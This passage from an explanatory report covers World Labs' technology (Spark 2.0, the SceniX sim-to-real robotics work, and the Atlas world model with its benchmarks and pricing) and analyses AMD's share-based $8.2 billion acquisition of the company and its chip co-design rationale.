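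In April World Labs released Spark 2.0, a new version of its open-source program for showing splats in a web browser. Marble's scenes had become too large for the devices people viewed them on. Most phones and laptops can draw between 1 and 5 million splats smoothly, but large scenes have tens of millions. A file with 10 million splats can take up 2.3 gigabytes, or about a tenth of that when compressed.

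Spark 2.0 avoids drawing detail that nobody can see. It repeatedly merges neighboring splats into larger ones until a single splat represents a whole object. To draw a view, it starts from that splat and keeps replacing whichever splat looks largest on screen with the smaller ones it was made from. It stops when every splat looks smaller than a pixel or the device reaches its limit. A distant tree may end up as a few splats and a nearby one as thousands.

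The program also downloads a rough version of the scene first, with about 64,000 splats, and fetches finer detail for the places the viewer looks at. Rubloff reports in *World Labs Releases Spark V2.0* that these methods let phones and headsets show scenes of more than 100 million splats.

### SceniX and training robots in simulation

World Labs bought SceniX, a robotics and simulation company, in July 2026. World Labs (2026) announced the purchase on July 21 without giving a price. Yunzhu Li, a SceniX co-founder and assistant professor at Columbia University, discussed the acquisition with Fei-Fei Li in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026), an interview by Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz.

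Robotics developers were already using Marble, but mainly for backgrounds. In a project with the simulation company Lightwheel, World Labs generated a scene from a 360-degree picture, converted it and loaded it into Isaac Sim. Engineers then had to add the robot and the objects it would handle. A mug in a Marble scene is a patch of splats on a counter, with no weight or friction, so a simulated robot can't pick it up. SceniX specialized in simulated objects that respond when a robot touches them.

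Its method is called real-to-sim-to-real. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) illustrates it with tasks such as packing a box with two robot arms. Engineers first record the real task, including the robot, its cameras, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the work. The system then uses these records to build a simulation with matching shapes, appearance and physics.

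The engineers then check the simulation by replaying the same fixed sequence of movements in it and on the real robot, without letting either robot correct itself. If the simulated box slides further than the real one, the simulation's friction is probably wrong.

Once the two match, the system creates thousands of variations by moving the box, changing the lighting, adding clutter, altering weights and shifting the cameras. The robot's policy, the program that chooses its movements, trains in all of them. Nobody has to put the box back after a failure, and the simulator can provide exact forces and positions that a real camera would miss. The engineers then install the trained policy on the real robot and use any weaknesses they find to decide what to train it on next.

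World Labs published results a week after the purchase. Policies that had trained only in simulation each ran for one hour on real robots without human help, on five tasks:

- routing a power cord around a refrigerator
- plugging in and unplugging cables
- moving test tubes
- picking single markers out of a pile
- picking single pencils out of a pile

The tasks used four types of robot. Cables are a demanding test because they bend in ways that are hard to simulate. World Labs says the policies used no real-world training data. This is true of the policies themselves, but the simulations used to train them came from recordings of the real tasks.

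A robot can also go an hour without failing even if its failure rate is high enough to matter in a factory. At two attempts a minute, an hour without failure means 120 successes in a row. A robot that fails 2.5 percent of the time would achieve that in about one hour out of 20, and it would fail about 24 times in an eight-hour shift.

World Labs also tested whether developers can use simulation to compare policies, which would save them many slow trials on real robots. The task was to pass a cube from one robot arm to the other. For each checkpoint, a version of a policy saved during training, the team ran 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones. In half of each set, the cube started outside the range of positions used in training. Policies that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, and they tended to fail with the cube in similar places in both settings.

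However, there are too few real trials to separate policies of similar quality. With 50 in each half, a measured success rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 points for 1,000 simulated trials. The test can therefore show that simulation distinguishes a good policy from a poor one, but not that it correctly ranks two policies with success rates of 75 and 85 percent.

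## Atlas, World Labs' model of September 2026

World Labs introduced Atlas on September 1, 2026, almost four weeks before it announced its sale to AMD. Given one or more pictures of a place, Atlas can generate a view or a video from any camera position, or output the place as a 3D scene. World Labs previously needed two models for this, RTFM to generate frames and Marble to produce scenes. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the company trained Atlas from scratch and will use it in future versions of Marble.

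### How the model works

World Labs calls Atlas a multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer. RTFM was an autoregressive diffusion transformer too, but Atlas handles more kinds of data.

"Multimodal" refers to text, images, depth maps and camera poses. A depth map is a picture in which each pixel records a distance instead of a color. Atlas treats a video as a series of images. Every image and depth map comes with its camera pose, so Atlas's input is a set of pictures located in space, which World Labs calls the spatial context. Rubloff points out in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* that RTFM also used poses but had no explicit geometry.

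Like RTFM, Atlas generates one element at a time from the earlier ones, but its sequence can mix all these kinds of data. A single model can learn all the tasks because each task is a different kind of sequence. For example, image generation is a caption followed by an image, and 3D reconstruction is photographs followed by depth maps.

Atlas generates each element with a version of diffusion called rectified flow. In training, a program mixes a real image *x* with random noise *ε* in varying proportions:

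*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tε*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the context, and learns to predict *x* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the image. To generate an image, Atlas starts with pure noise, then repeatedly predicts this direction and moves a small step along it.

The model needs several steps because its first prediction is an average. Suppose the context leaves open whether a sofa is black or white. The best first prediction is halfway between the two, so a single large step would produce a gray sofa. After a small step, the mixture leans slightly towards one color, and later predictions follow it. More steps usually give a better picture but take longer, and World Labs can adjust the number to suit the task.

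Like most current image generators, Atlas denoises a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands to full size.

The network that makes the predictions is a transformer, so each part of a new picture can draw on every part of the context. Because language models are also autoregressive transformers, World Labs can use methods that engineers developed to run chatbots efficiently. One of them, KV caching, stores intermediate results for the context so that the GPUs don't recompute them for every new frame.

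### From two photographs to a 3D scene

A lamp that appears 200 pixels to the right of the center of a photograph could be 3 or 6 meters away. A second photograph, taken 1 meter to the right of the first and facing the same way, shows which. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the lamp would appear 133 pixels to the left of the center in the second photograph if it were 3 meters away, and 33 pixels to the right if it were 6 meters away. In this example, it appears 133 pixels to the left, so it is 3 meters away and 0.6 meters to the right of the first camera.

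A user gives Atlas both photographs with their poses and asks for the view from a third position, 1 meter in front of the first camera. Atlas adds the third pose to the sequence with noise in place of the missing picture, then denoises it. The lamp is 2 meters from the new position, so in a correct picture it appears 300 pixels to the right of the center and one and a half times as large as in the first photograph. Atlas learned in training to generate pictures that agree with the others in the context, and it doesn't do this trigonometry explicitly.

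Atlas also generates a depth map for the new view, which should show 2 meters at the lamp's pixels. The depth and the pose together place each pixel in space. A point 300 pixels to the right at a depth of 2 meters lies 0.6 meters to the right (2 × 300/1,000), which matches the lamp's position found from the two photographs. Repeating this for every pixel in several views gives a point cloud, a large set of colored points. Atlas then fills the gaps and converts the cloud into Gaussian splats.

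The new view can then join the context, so that anything Atlas had to invent in it stays the same in later views.

Users who don't know the poses can still supply photographs, as long as they overlap enough for software to work the poses out. A World Labs co-founder, evidently Justin Johnson, explained this in a Hacker News thread that johnsutor (2026) started. Users can also choose the poses themselves. To make a one-minute video, World Labs placed seven unrelated pictures in space, and Atlas generated a continuous world between them along a camera path that the team designed by hand.

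Atlas invents less of a scene when it has more pictures. World Labs demonstrated this with an aerial view of a house and garden. From one photograph taken on the ground, Atlas reproduced the garden correctly but made up everything around it. With a second photograph, it also got the cottage next to the garden right, and with a third, which showed the main house, the whole scene was accurate. For architects and surveyors, who may not want anything invented, Atlas has a mode that predicts depth only for what the pictures show.

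World Labs says Atlas's context can hold more than a hundred images. One Hacker News user wondered whether Atlas could combine every photograph ever taken into a model of the whole world. The project's leader replied that Atlas has a limited context, as language models do, but that software could swap pictures in and out as the camera moves. RTFM already did something similar by retrieving only frames with nearby poses.

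### The camera-control test

World Labs published results from two evaluations, one of camera control and one of 3D reconstruction. In each trial of the camera test, Atlas and a rival video model received the same picture and a sequence of one to three camera movements. These included pans (turning the camera sideways), trucks (sliding it sideways) and cranes (raising or lowering it). Outside raters judged which video followed the intended path better.

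Evaluators preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 in 75 percent of votes, to Gemini Omni Flash in 81 percent, to Happy Horse 1.1 in 86 percent, to FLUX 3 in 93 percent and to Seedance 2.5 in 94 percent. Atlas's advantage was larger for more complex paths.

But Atlas received the exact camera path, while its rivals received a description in words. An instruction to truck right doesn't specify how far or how fast, so a model could follow it and still miss the path the raters had in mind. Each additional movement adds uncertainty, which may explain why Atlas's lead grew. World Labs acknowledges that more sophisticated prompts might have helped some rivals. It used text because that is the most common way to describe camera movements to a video model.

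The test is therefore good evidence that a filmmaker who wants a particular shot will get closer to it with Atlas than by describing it to one of these rivals. It can't show whether Atlas would beat a model that also accepted exact paths. The raters judged only the camera's movement, so the test also doesn't show that Atlas's videos look better. World Labs didn't report how many raters or votes there were, so small differences, such as 93 versus 94 percent, may be due to chance.

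### The reconstruction test

In the second evaluation, each model received a few photographs, along with the camera's position and orientation for each, and predicted the 3D position of every pixel. World Labs compared Atlas with five models that specialize in this task, using seven public datasets. Atlas's error averaged 2.53 percent of the true distance, or about 10 centimeters for a point 4 meters away. The next-best model, Pi3X, averaged 2.87 percent, or about 11.5 centimeters.

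The table gives World Labs' results for Atlas, Pi3X and VGGT-Ω. On each dataset, the best of the five specialists was either Pi3X or VGGT-Ω.

| Dataset | Typical scenes | Atlas | Pi3X | VGGT-Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | objects in a laboratory | 8.6 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| ETH3D | buildings and outdoor areas | 9.3 | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| KITTI | streets seen from a car | 60.0 | 60.2 | 101.4 |
| NRGBD | computer-generated rooms | 6.5 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
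| 7-Scenes | small indoor spaces | 37.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |
| Tanks and Temples | large objects and buildings | 42.4 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| ScanNet | rooms | 12.4 | 15.7 | 36.6 |
| Average | | 25.3 | 28.7 | 36.4 |

Atlas tied with Pi3X and lost to VGGT-Ω on Tanks and Temples. On KITTI, its lead over Pi3X was too small to matter. KITTI has a large effect on the averages because its errors are so big. Without it, Atlas's average error would be 19.5 and Pi3X's 23.4, a wider gap. But choosing the better of Pi3X and VGGT-Ω for each dataset would give an average error of 26.7, only slightly worse than Atlas's. Atlas's result is impressive because it is a general model that also generates video, yet it did at least as well as the specialists on almost every dataset.

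World Labs ran all the rival models itself to test every model under the same conditions. But it chose those conditions, and a rival's developers might have found settings that suited their model better.

Another possible problem is contamination, meaning overlap between a model's training data and the test. One of the five specialists carries a contamination notice, but overlap would probably make that model look better than it is, so it can't explain Atlas's lead. World Labs describes Atlas's training data only as large and diverse, so outsiders can't check whether it includes any of the test datasets, which have been public for years.

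An average error of 2.5 percent is small enough for a film set or a rough floor plan, but not for ordering fitted cupboards. More photographs should reduce the error, since the test used only a few per scene. One Hacker News user asked whether Atlas could replace photogrammetry, the usual way to measure a place from many photographs, when accuracy matters. World Labs' staff did not answer this question, though they answered many others in the thread.

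### Moving scenes

World Labs also describes Atlas as a simulator of space and time. Its main demonstration recreates "bullet time", the film effect in which the action freezes while the camera circles it. Studios have traditionally needed a ring of many cameras to film it. World Labs' staff filmed events with three to five phones and action cameras, and Atlas generated the views in between.

For robotics, the team recorded two large spaces on a phone and gave Atlas 24 frames of each. Atlas reconstructed the spaces and generated the color and depth images that a robot's cameras would record as it moved through them.

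One Hacker News user noticed that time always seemed to stand still in the videos while the camera moved, and suspected that Atlas handled time worse than space. The co-founder replied that Atlas can produce some motion, such as cars driving through a New York made of candy, but agreed that World Labs needed to improve this. Another user noticed that some of the falling dominoes in one scene appeared and vanished.

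In the same thread, the co-founder placed Atlas somewhere between a renderer and a simulator, and defined simulators as models that predict how a world responds to actions. Atlas mostly doesn't make such predictions. It can show a robot what a corridor looks like from the far end, but the published examples don't show it predicting what happens when the robot pushes a box. For tasks that involve handling objects, World Labs says Atlas "aids in building a simulation". The methods of SceniX, the robotics company that World Labs bought in July, could still be used for these tasks.

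A game developer on Hacker News called Atlas useless for planning game levels because it produced splats, and games need solid surfaces for characters to stand on. Another user replied that other programs can turn splats into meshes. World Labs added its own converter in November.

The co-founder also compared Atlas with Google's Genie 3. A Genie 3 user can walk forward using keyboard commands but can influence the world only through the starting picture and the text prompt. An Atlas user can put a picture of a particular kitchen at a chosen spot, and Atlas will build the surroundings to match. Atlas can also export 3D geometry, while Genie 3 produces only pixels.

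### Frameboy

Users of the original Atlas could wait tens of seconds to several minutes for a video. On November 5, World Labs released Frameboy, a demonstration that runs a faster version of Atlas on cloud GPUs and streams the frames to a web browser as the user moves the camera. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) gives the demonstration's top speed as 15 frames a second. It looks less smooth than film, which usually runs at 24 frames a second, but it reacts quickly enough for the user to look around.

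World Labs didn't explain how it made Atlas faster. In its September post, it mentioned distillation as one method that suits Atlas's design. In distillation, a second model learns to reach a similar result in fewer denoising steps.

Frameboy is a remake of the 2025 RTFM demonstration. Atlas is much larger than RTFM, and World Labs trained it on orders of magnitude more data. RTFM mainly filled in views between existing ones, while Atlas can create a scene from one picture or a caption. For Frameboy's imaginary scenes, Atlas generated more views from one picture in advance. These views define most of the scene before the user enters it, so the fast version has to generate less new content.

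Frameboy's extra ability makes it more expensive to run than RTFM. RTFM needed a single H100, whereas World Labs says Frameboy requires a powerful GPU server and is "not cheap" compared with drawing a scene on the user's own device. World Labs expects better hardware and software to lower the cost.

Frameboy's users could visit only scenes that World Labs had chosen. To explore their own, they needed Viewfinder, a separate web program still in closed testing. Viewfinder let them build a scene one frame at a time and then switch to the live view.

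### General release, prices and access

Atlas had been available only to selected partners since September. On November 12, World Labs opened it to everyone, through web tools and an API for other companies' software. World Labs lists four tools:

- Viewfinder reconstructs a scene from pictures and renders camera paths through it.
- Chisel lets users build a scene from simple shapes before Atlas fills in its appearance.
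- Splats to Mesh converts splats into surfaces for games.
- Relight changes a scene's lighting.

Atlas also works with Blender, a free 3D design program.

Zhang (2026) tried the tools for *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城*, an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr. A frame in Viewfinder cost 50 credits, a set of rendered views in Chisel about 160, and a complete splat scene 5,000. New users received 10,000 free credits, enough for 200 frames or two splat scenes. Chisel's built-in agent, which arranges the shapes, runs on Google's Gemini 4 Argon and costs an extra 10,000 credits per million output tokens.

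According to *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation* (Foroudian, 2026), World Labs hadn't published a full price list in dollars by November 17. Foroudian mentions unconfirmed reports of $5 for a splat scene and $0.50 for a minute of live exploration. If these are right, a thousand credits cost a dollar and a Viewfinder frame costs five cents. A splat scene would cost about four times the median API cost of a Marble scene, which World Labs reported as $1.28 in June. Live exploration would cost $30 an hour, so for sessions longer than ten minutes, buying the splats and exploring them on one's own device would be cheaper.

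World Labs hasn't released Atlas's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. ar-go.co's *Atlas by World Labs* describes the model as proprietary and available only in the cloud. World Labs' *Terms of Service*, in a version from before the November release, give customers a limited, non-transferable licence that World Labs can revoke. A film studio or robotics company that builds its work around Atlas therefore depends on World Labs to keep the service running. Zhang advised users to select the United States or Canada as their region so the tools would work properly, although a Chinese phone number was enough to register.

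For the test, Zhang uploaded an AI-generated sketch in the style of a notebook doodle, with small houses, a tree, a smiling sun and a winding path. Chisel first made a reference picture from it. The agent then built a plain 3D model, adding windows, signs and camera positions, and corrected objects that floated or passed through one another. It also offered several combinations of weather, time of day and mood for the final pictures. Zhang also used the tools to build a version of the hillside city of Chongqing.

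Zhang independently tested how the tools work but didn't measure Atlas's accuracy or repeat either of World Labs' evaluations. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in World Labs, called Atlas the biggest step in 3D generation and reconstruction since generative AI took off. Foroudian recommended Atlas mainly for experiments and early drafts until businesses know more about its costs and the quality of its exported meshes.

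## The September 2026 agreement: price, payment in shares and market reaction

AMD and World Labs reportedly signed their $8.2 billion agreement on Saturday, September 26, 2026, two days before they announced it. The companies expected to complete the sale by the end of the year if regulators approved it, according to The Straits Times. They completed it on November 13.

### How the price became a number of shares

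The agreement fixed the price in dollars, so the number of shares depended on AMD's stock price shortly before closing. That number was reportedly $8.2 billion divided by the stock's volume-weighted average price over the ten trading days ending on the second trading day before closing.

A VWAP weights each trade by the number of shares in it. If 10 million shares trade at $600 and 30 million at $520, the simple average is $560 but the VWAP is $540, because most of the shares traded at the lower price. Averaging over ten days instead of one also makes the result depend less on any single day.

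The deal closed on November 13, so the ten days ran from October 29 to November 11. They included AMD's quarterly results on November 3 and the sharp fall in technology shares on November 5. Trading is usually heavy on such days, so those two probably counted for more in the average than the quiet ones.

AMD issued nearly 15 million shares, which implies an average price of about $547 per share if they covered the full $8.2 billion. The average was lower if they covered only part of it. For example, AMD already owned some of World Labs and had no reason to issue shares for its own stake. If that stake was 5 percent and counted towards the $8.2 billion, the average was about $520.

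Paying for the purchase with new shares diluted AMD's existing shareholders, reducing their percentage of the company. The table shows how the average price affects this dilution. It uses the 1,630,410,843 shares outstanding on January 30, 2026, a count that may have changed somewhat by November.

| Average AMD share price | New shares | Sellers' stake in AMD afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 16.4 million | 1.00% |
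| $547 (implied by the actual issue) | 15.0 million | 0.91% |
| $600 | 13.7 million | 0.83% |

A shareholder who owned 1 percent of AMD before the sale owned about 0.991 percent afterwards. AMD now includes World Labs, so the shareholder loses value only if World Labs is worth less to AMD than the new shares were.

In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI, a customer, a warrant to buy up to 160 million shares at one cent each (AMD, 2025). That is nearly ten times as many shares as World Labs' owners received. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys Instinct GPUs. If it earns all of them, it will pay AMD $1.6 million for almost 9 percent of the company.

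### Who bore the risk of a falling share price

Until the ten-day window opened, AMD's existing shareholders bore the risk of a fall in its share price, because the company would then have to issue more shares to reach $8.2 billion.

A fall in AMD's share price seems to have increased the number of shares it issued for World Labs. When AMD announced the deal, its market value was roughly $1 trillion, or about $613 a share based on the January share count. At that price, it would have issued 13.4 million shares. The average price in the window used to set the number of shares was about 11 percent lower, so AMD issued 1.6 million more. Those extra shares are about 0.1 percent of the company, so the fall added little to the dilution.

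After the window closed on November 11, the number of shares was fixed and the sellers bore the risk of changes in AMD's share price. If the price rises or falls by 10 percent from the average, the sellers together gain or lose about $820 million.

The two sides shared the risk of changes in AMD's share price during the window. Suppose AMD's shares trade at $600 for the first half of the window and at $500 for the second, with equal volume in each. The VWAP is $550, so the sellers get 14.9 million shares. At the latest price of $500, those shares are worth about $7.5 billion, roughly $750 million less than the $8.2 billion price. The actual sell-off came on the sixth of the ten days. If AMD's shares fell that day and stayed down, World Labs' owners received less than $8.2 billion at market prices.

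When AMD bought Xilinx, Xilinx's shareholders were to receive a fixed number of AMD shares, so they gained when AMD's price rose before the closing. World Labs' owners gave up that kind of gain in return for protection against a fall in AMD's price before the window.

### Why AMD paid in shares

Paying in shares let AMD keep its cash for other commitments, such as its promised investment in Anthropic. It also suited AMD because its share price had, according to The Straits Times, almost tripled in 2026.

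AMD's high share price didn't make World Labs cheap, because AMD could have sold the same 15 million shares to other investors for about $8.2 billion in cash. Paying in shares saved AMD's shareholders money only if the market was overvaluing AMD at the time. If the market was undervaluing AMD, they paid more than $8.2 billion.

The sellers, too, may have preferred shares. US tax law often lets people who exchange one company's shares for another's postpone the tax on their gain until they sell the new shares. The sellers would also share in any profit World Labs' work adds to AMD, although they would own less than 1 percent of the company.

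### What the private placement means for the sellers

AMD reportedly issued the shares in a private placement, in which a company gives or sells shares directly to a limited group without first registering the offer with the US securities regulator, the SEC. Registration protects the public by giving people detailed information before they invest. The law allows exceptions for smaller groups of investors who can look after themselves, such as venture capital firms.

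In exchange, the recipients can't immediately resell the shares on the stock market. Under the SEC's Rule 144, outside investors in a company like AMD usually have to wait six months, in this case until the middle of May 2027. AMD can shorten the wait by registering the shares for resale. Buyers in such deals often agree to this because the sellers would otherwise have to hold a volatile stock for the full period.

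The wait before the shares can be sold makes them less valuable to the people who receive them. A World Labs investor who would accept 10 percent less for shares that could be sold immediately would value the whole package at about $7.4 billion. AMD's shareholders don't save a matching amount, because the new shares dilute them as much as ordinary shares would.

Rule 144 has stricter limits for a company's senior executives, who may include Li. In any three months they can sell no more than 1 percent of the company's shares or its average weekly trading volume, whichever is larger. One percent of AMD is about 16 million shares, more than AMD issued for all of World Labs, so this limit won't constrain Li's sales. AMD's insider trading rules will probably restrict them more, because executives often know about results or deals before the public does.

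The sellers are also unlikely to push down AMD's share price when the restriction ends. Investors typically trade tens of millions of AMD shares a day, so even if every seller sold all their shares at once, the sales would total less than an ordinary day's trading.

### What the earlier investors received

Besides AMD, Nvidia and Autodesk, World Labs' February 2026 investors included the investment firm Emerson Collective, the fund manager Fidelity and the Singaporean internet company Sea, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). World Labs didn't publish each investor's stake, but the reported valuation allows an estimate.

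At AMD's price, the February investors' stake was worth $1.64 billion if it was a fifth of World Labs, or $1.37 billion if it was a sixth. Autodesk's $200 million would have grown to between $273 million and $328 million, or 500,000 to 600,000 AMD shares. These figures are slightly too high if World Labs issued more shares after February, for example to buy SceniX.

The 2024 investors did much better. Someone who invested at a $1 billion valuation would have received up to 6.8 times their investment, after the dilution in February. The reported valuation was above $1 billion, which would make the return smaller, but investors in the earlier of the two 2024 rounds probably paid less per share and earned more.

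Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. This right matters when a start-up sells for less than it raised. World Labs had raised about $1.23 billion and sold for nearly seven times that, so its investors would have done better by taking their percentage of the price than by taking their money back.

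Nvidia owned part of World Labs and AMD paid in shares, so Nvidia presumably became a shareholder in AMD, its main rival. If Nvidia invested $100 million in February, that investment became at most about 300,000 AMD shares, or 0.02 percent of the company, which is too small to give Nvidia any influence over AMD. Losing its stake in World Labs probably matters more to Nvidia, because a start-up's investors can learn about its plans early and have a say in who buys it.

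AMD already owned part of World Labs, so the $8.2 billion could be either the value of the whole company or the amount the other owners received. If AMD held 5 percent, for example, it would have issued $7.8 billion of shares in the first case, while World Labs would have been worth $8.6 billion in the second. AMD hasn't disclosed the size of its investment, so the true difference is unclear.

US accounting rules require a buyer that takes over a company to revalue any stake it already holds and record any gain as profit. AMD's accounts for the last quarter of 2026 should therefore include a gain if it valued its existing stake at the deal price. The gain brings in no cash and is not evidence of whether buying the rest was a good decision.

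Li called Su a great friend and an early investor in World Labs, as Oreskovic reported in *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li's physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (2026). Li probably meant AMD's investment, which Su oversaw as chief executive, not Su's own money.

### The price per employee

The Straits Times reported that World Labs had about 70 employees in September, including the robotics experts who joined from SceniX. AMD therefore paid about $117 million per employee, more than 50 times what it paid per employee for Silo AI.

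Investors probably owned at least a third of World Labs, which leaves at most about $5.5 billion for the founders and staff, or an average of $78 million each. The four founders probably received much more than the average and recent recruits much less. Some of the shares may also depend on people staying at AMD for several years, as is common in acquisitions. Accountants treat such shares as future pay, not as part of the purchase price.

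Price per employee works best as a measure for companies that sell their people's time, as Silo AI largely did. World Labs also owned trained models, software, training data and customer contracts. Two companies with equally good models can have very different prices per employee if one hired fewer people. Still, AMD's announcement describes the purchase as bringing "leading AI model research expertise", which suggests that AMD was mainly paying for researchers. Models like Atlas can become outdated within a year or two, and AMD will then depend on the same people to build the next one.

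### Revenue and other companies' valuations

World Labs had not published its revenue. AMD's market value at the time was about 19 times its annualized revenue (four times the latest quarter's). To be worth $8.2 billion at the same ratio, World Labs would have needed about $440 million in annual revenue. At the unconfirmed price of $5 per splat scene, that would mean selling 88 million scenes a year.

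World Labs' revenue was almost certainly far below this, since Atlas wasn't yet on general sale and Marble's subscription business was probably still small. Buyers of young AI companies mostly pay for expected growth, so a high ratio of price to revenue is normal, but outsiders can't calculate the ratio for World Labs.

World Labs' earlier valuations are a better guide. The price was 64 percent above the $5 billion valuation reported early in 2026, or 37 percent above the total if the $5 billion excluded the money raised in February. Buyers normally pay more per share for a whole company than investors pay for a small stake, because they gain control. For listed companies, the premium is commonly 20 to 40 percent. World Labs had also bought SceniX and introduced Atlas since February, so the increase is understandable.

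However, investors' valuations can be too high. Some of World Labs' February investors, such as Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk, had commercial reasons to support it besides the return on their shares. Such investors may accept a higher price than someone who wants only a financial return.

The closest comparison is perhaps AMI Labs, which also works on world models and has a famous founder, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. He launched it in March 2026, and it reportedly raised about $1 billion that month at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, or $4.5 billion after it. Investors thus valued the two laboratories similarly early in the year, even though World Labs already had a product on sale and AMI Labs had only just started. AMD paid 1.8 times AMI Labs' March valuation for World Labs, but it did so six months later and for full control.

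Nvidia had recently agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion, according to The Straits Times. Hugging Face runs an established website where developers, including many who use AMD's chips, share AI models. World Labs cost more than 60 percent as much and had far fewer users. AMD's guaranteed price for Taalas, its other large purchase of 2026, was nearly seven times what Taalas had raised from investors, almost the same multiple as for World Labs. The similar multiples show what AMD was willing to pay for start-ups in 2026, but not that either price was sensible.

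### Whether AMD paid too much

The strongest reason to think that AMD overpaid is that it already had much of what it wanted. It owned part of World Labs, and its engineers were learning about the chip requirements of world models through a partnership that began in 2025. AMD could have extended the partnership, or invested another few hundred million dollars, and kept most of the $8.2 billion.

World Labs' technical lead also looked small, because Atlas only narrowly beat the best specialist model in the company's own reconstruction test. Google and Nvidia develop world models too, with much larger budgets. A laboratory with 70 people can lose much of its value if a few of them leave.

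AMD could earn a return on the acquisition through additional chip sales, even if World Labs doesn't make a large profit selling 3D scenes. AMD keeps about 54 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products. To earn 10 percent a year on the price, or $820 million before tax, it would need roughly $1.5 billion a year in extra sales, which is less than 3 percent of its current annual revenue. If running World Labs costs $300 million a year, an illustrative figure, AMD would need about $2.1 billion in extra sales, or just under 4 percent of revenue. One better design decision in a future generation of GPUs could plausibly bring in that much.

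AMD also acquired whatever World Labs had left of the $1 billion it raised in February. If $600 million remained, the net price was about $7.6 billion. If AMD had chosen a looser partnership instead, another company could have bought World Labs. Nvidia was already an investor, and Li told Bloomberg that World Labs' growing ambitions had increased its need for computing power. To meet that need, World Labs would have had to keep raising money or find an owner with plenty of chips.

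The extra sales only justify the price if AMD wouldn't have made them anyway. AMD's revenue was already growing fast, mostly for reasons unrelated to World Labs, so it will be hard to isolate the laboratory's contribution. On the available evidence, $8.2 billion was probably more than World Labs would have been worth on its own. But AMD could afford the gamble, and it was also paying to keep the laboratory away from competitors.

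For AMD's shareholders, the first effect will be slightly lower earnings per share. At its latest quarter's rate, AMD earns about $9.6 billion a year. With 0.92 percent more shares, it must earn about $88 million more a year to keep earnings per share the same. World Labs probably loses money, which would lower AMD's profit. Each $100 million of losses before tax would equal about 1 percent of AMD's annual profit.

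### How the stock market reacted

AMD's shares were roughly flat in after-hours trading on September 28, Oreskovic reported. They had risen strongly until then, and AMD had just become one of the few companies worth $1 trillion.

The flat reaction doesn't show that investors thought the price was fair, because the purchase cost only about 0.8 percent of AMD's market value. If every investor had decided that World Labs was worthless, AMD's shares should have fallen by that percentage, or about $5 each. If they had all thought it was worth twice the price, the shares should have risen by the same amount. AMD's shares often move by 2 or 3 percent in a day without important company news, so either reaction could easily go unnoticed.

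A change in AMD's share price would have had to be around 6 percent, or about $60 billion in market value, to stand out clearly. Investors would have had to believe that buying World Labs would raise or lower AMD's value by more than seven times the purchase price. After-hours trading is a particularly poor test because few people take part, and many large investors wait until the next day to study a deal.

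The later fall in AMD's shares isn't evidence about the purchase either. Between the announcement and the averaging window, AMD's share price dropped by about $66, which cut its market value by more than $100 billion, about 13 times what AMD paid for World Labs. Even a complete loss on the deal could explain only a small part of the drop.

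## Why AMD wanted a model laboratory

AMD's main stated reason for buying World Labs was to learn earlier how AI models are changing. In its announcement, which Gibson summarizes in *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (2026), AMD predicted that reasoning, robotics and simulation would make more varied demands on chips. World Labs' researchers would help AMD understand those workloads and plan its future products.

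Lisa Su gave a similar reason on Bloomberg Television on the day of the announcement. She said AMD will build better systems the more it understands "end to end", from the chip to the finished application (The Straits Times). The purchase also lets AMD offer models to its data center customers.

Fei-Fei Li's reasons had more to do with what World Labs lacked. World Labs wrote that it needed to grow, reach more users and get "closer to the hardware". Li argued in a post, quoted in Dina's *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'* (2026), that AI can't be efficient or grow large enough without a dedicated hardware effort. She told Bloomberg that the deal would speed up a "flywheel" between software and hardware. Engineers would learn from the researchers' models what to improve in the chips, and the researchers would use the better chips to build better models.

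Developing models and chips together in this way is called co-design. It is AMD's most specific reason, and it depends on how early the researchers give advice and how unusual their models are.

### Chips take years and models take months

A new GPU usually takes about three years to go from first plans to first sales. Engineers decide early how to divide the chip's area and power between arithmetic, memory and links to other chips. They then spend many months on detailed circuits, trial chips and testing, and changing the basic plan at that stage would cause a long delay. AMD releases new Instinct GPUs about once a year because several teams work on different generations at the same time.

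In January 2026, Su said at CES that work on the MI500 series was well under way for a 2027 launch, according to Rev's transcript. AMD therefore probably began planning the MI500 around early 2024, when Li was founding World Labs. The chip's designers would have made their main decisions before Marble, RTFM or Atlas existed.

A GPU that AMD began planning when the sale closed in November 2026 would reach customers in late 2029. Atlas came out a year after the test version of Marble, and at that pace World Labs would be three generations past Atlas by then. Its researchers can tell AMD what they are trying now, perhaps a year before outsiders read about it, but they don't know what they will be building in 2029.

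A model laboratory's researchers can give chip designers the most useful advice on trends that outlast any one model. While developing Atlas, World Labs trained a series of increasingly large models and found that each increase in training compute brought new abilities. Engineers can also use such experiments to learn how computing needs grow, for example whether a larger model runs short of memory or arithmetic capacity first. Other features change too fast to plan a chip around. For example, World Labs went from taking minutes to produce an Atlas video to offering live exploration in about two months.

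AMD can also act on advice without designing a whole new GPU. Engineers can rewrite a slow kernel in weeks. AMD builds its GPUs from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that it combines in one package, so it can vary a design for different uses. The MI430X, for example, is a version of the MI400 series for high-precision scientific calculations.

Taalas, which builds a single model into each chip, works faster still. It can turn a finished model into a chip in about two months, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization*. But World Labs has been replacing its models too quickly for such chips.

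### What a world model asks of a GPU

Atlas denoises a whole picture at once, while a language model generates one token at a time, so the two use a chip differently.

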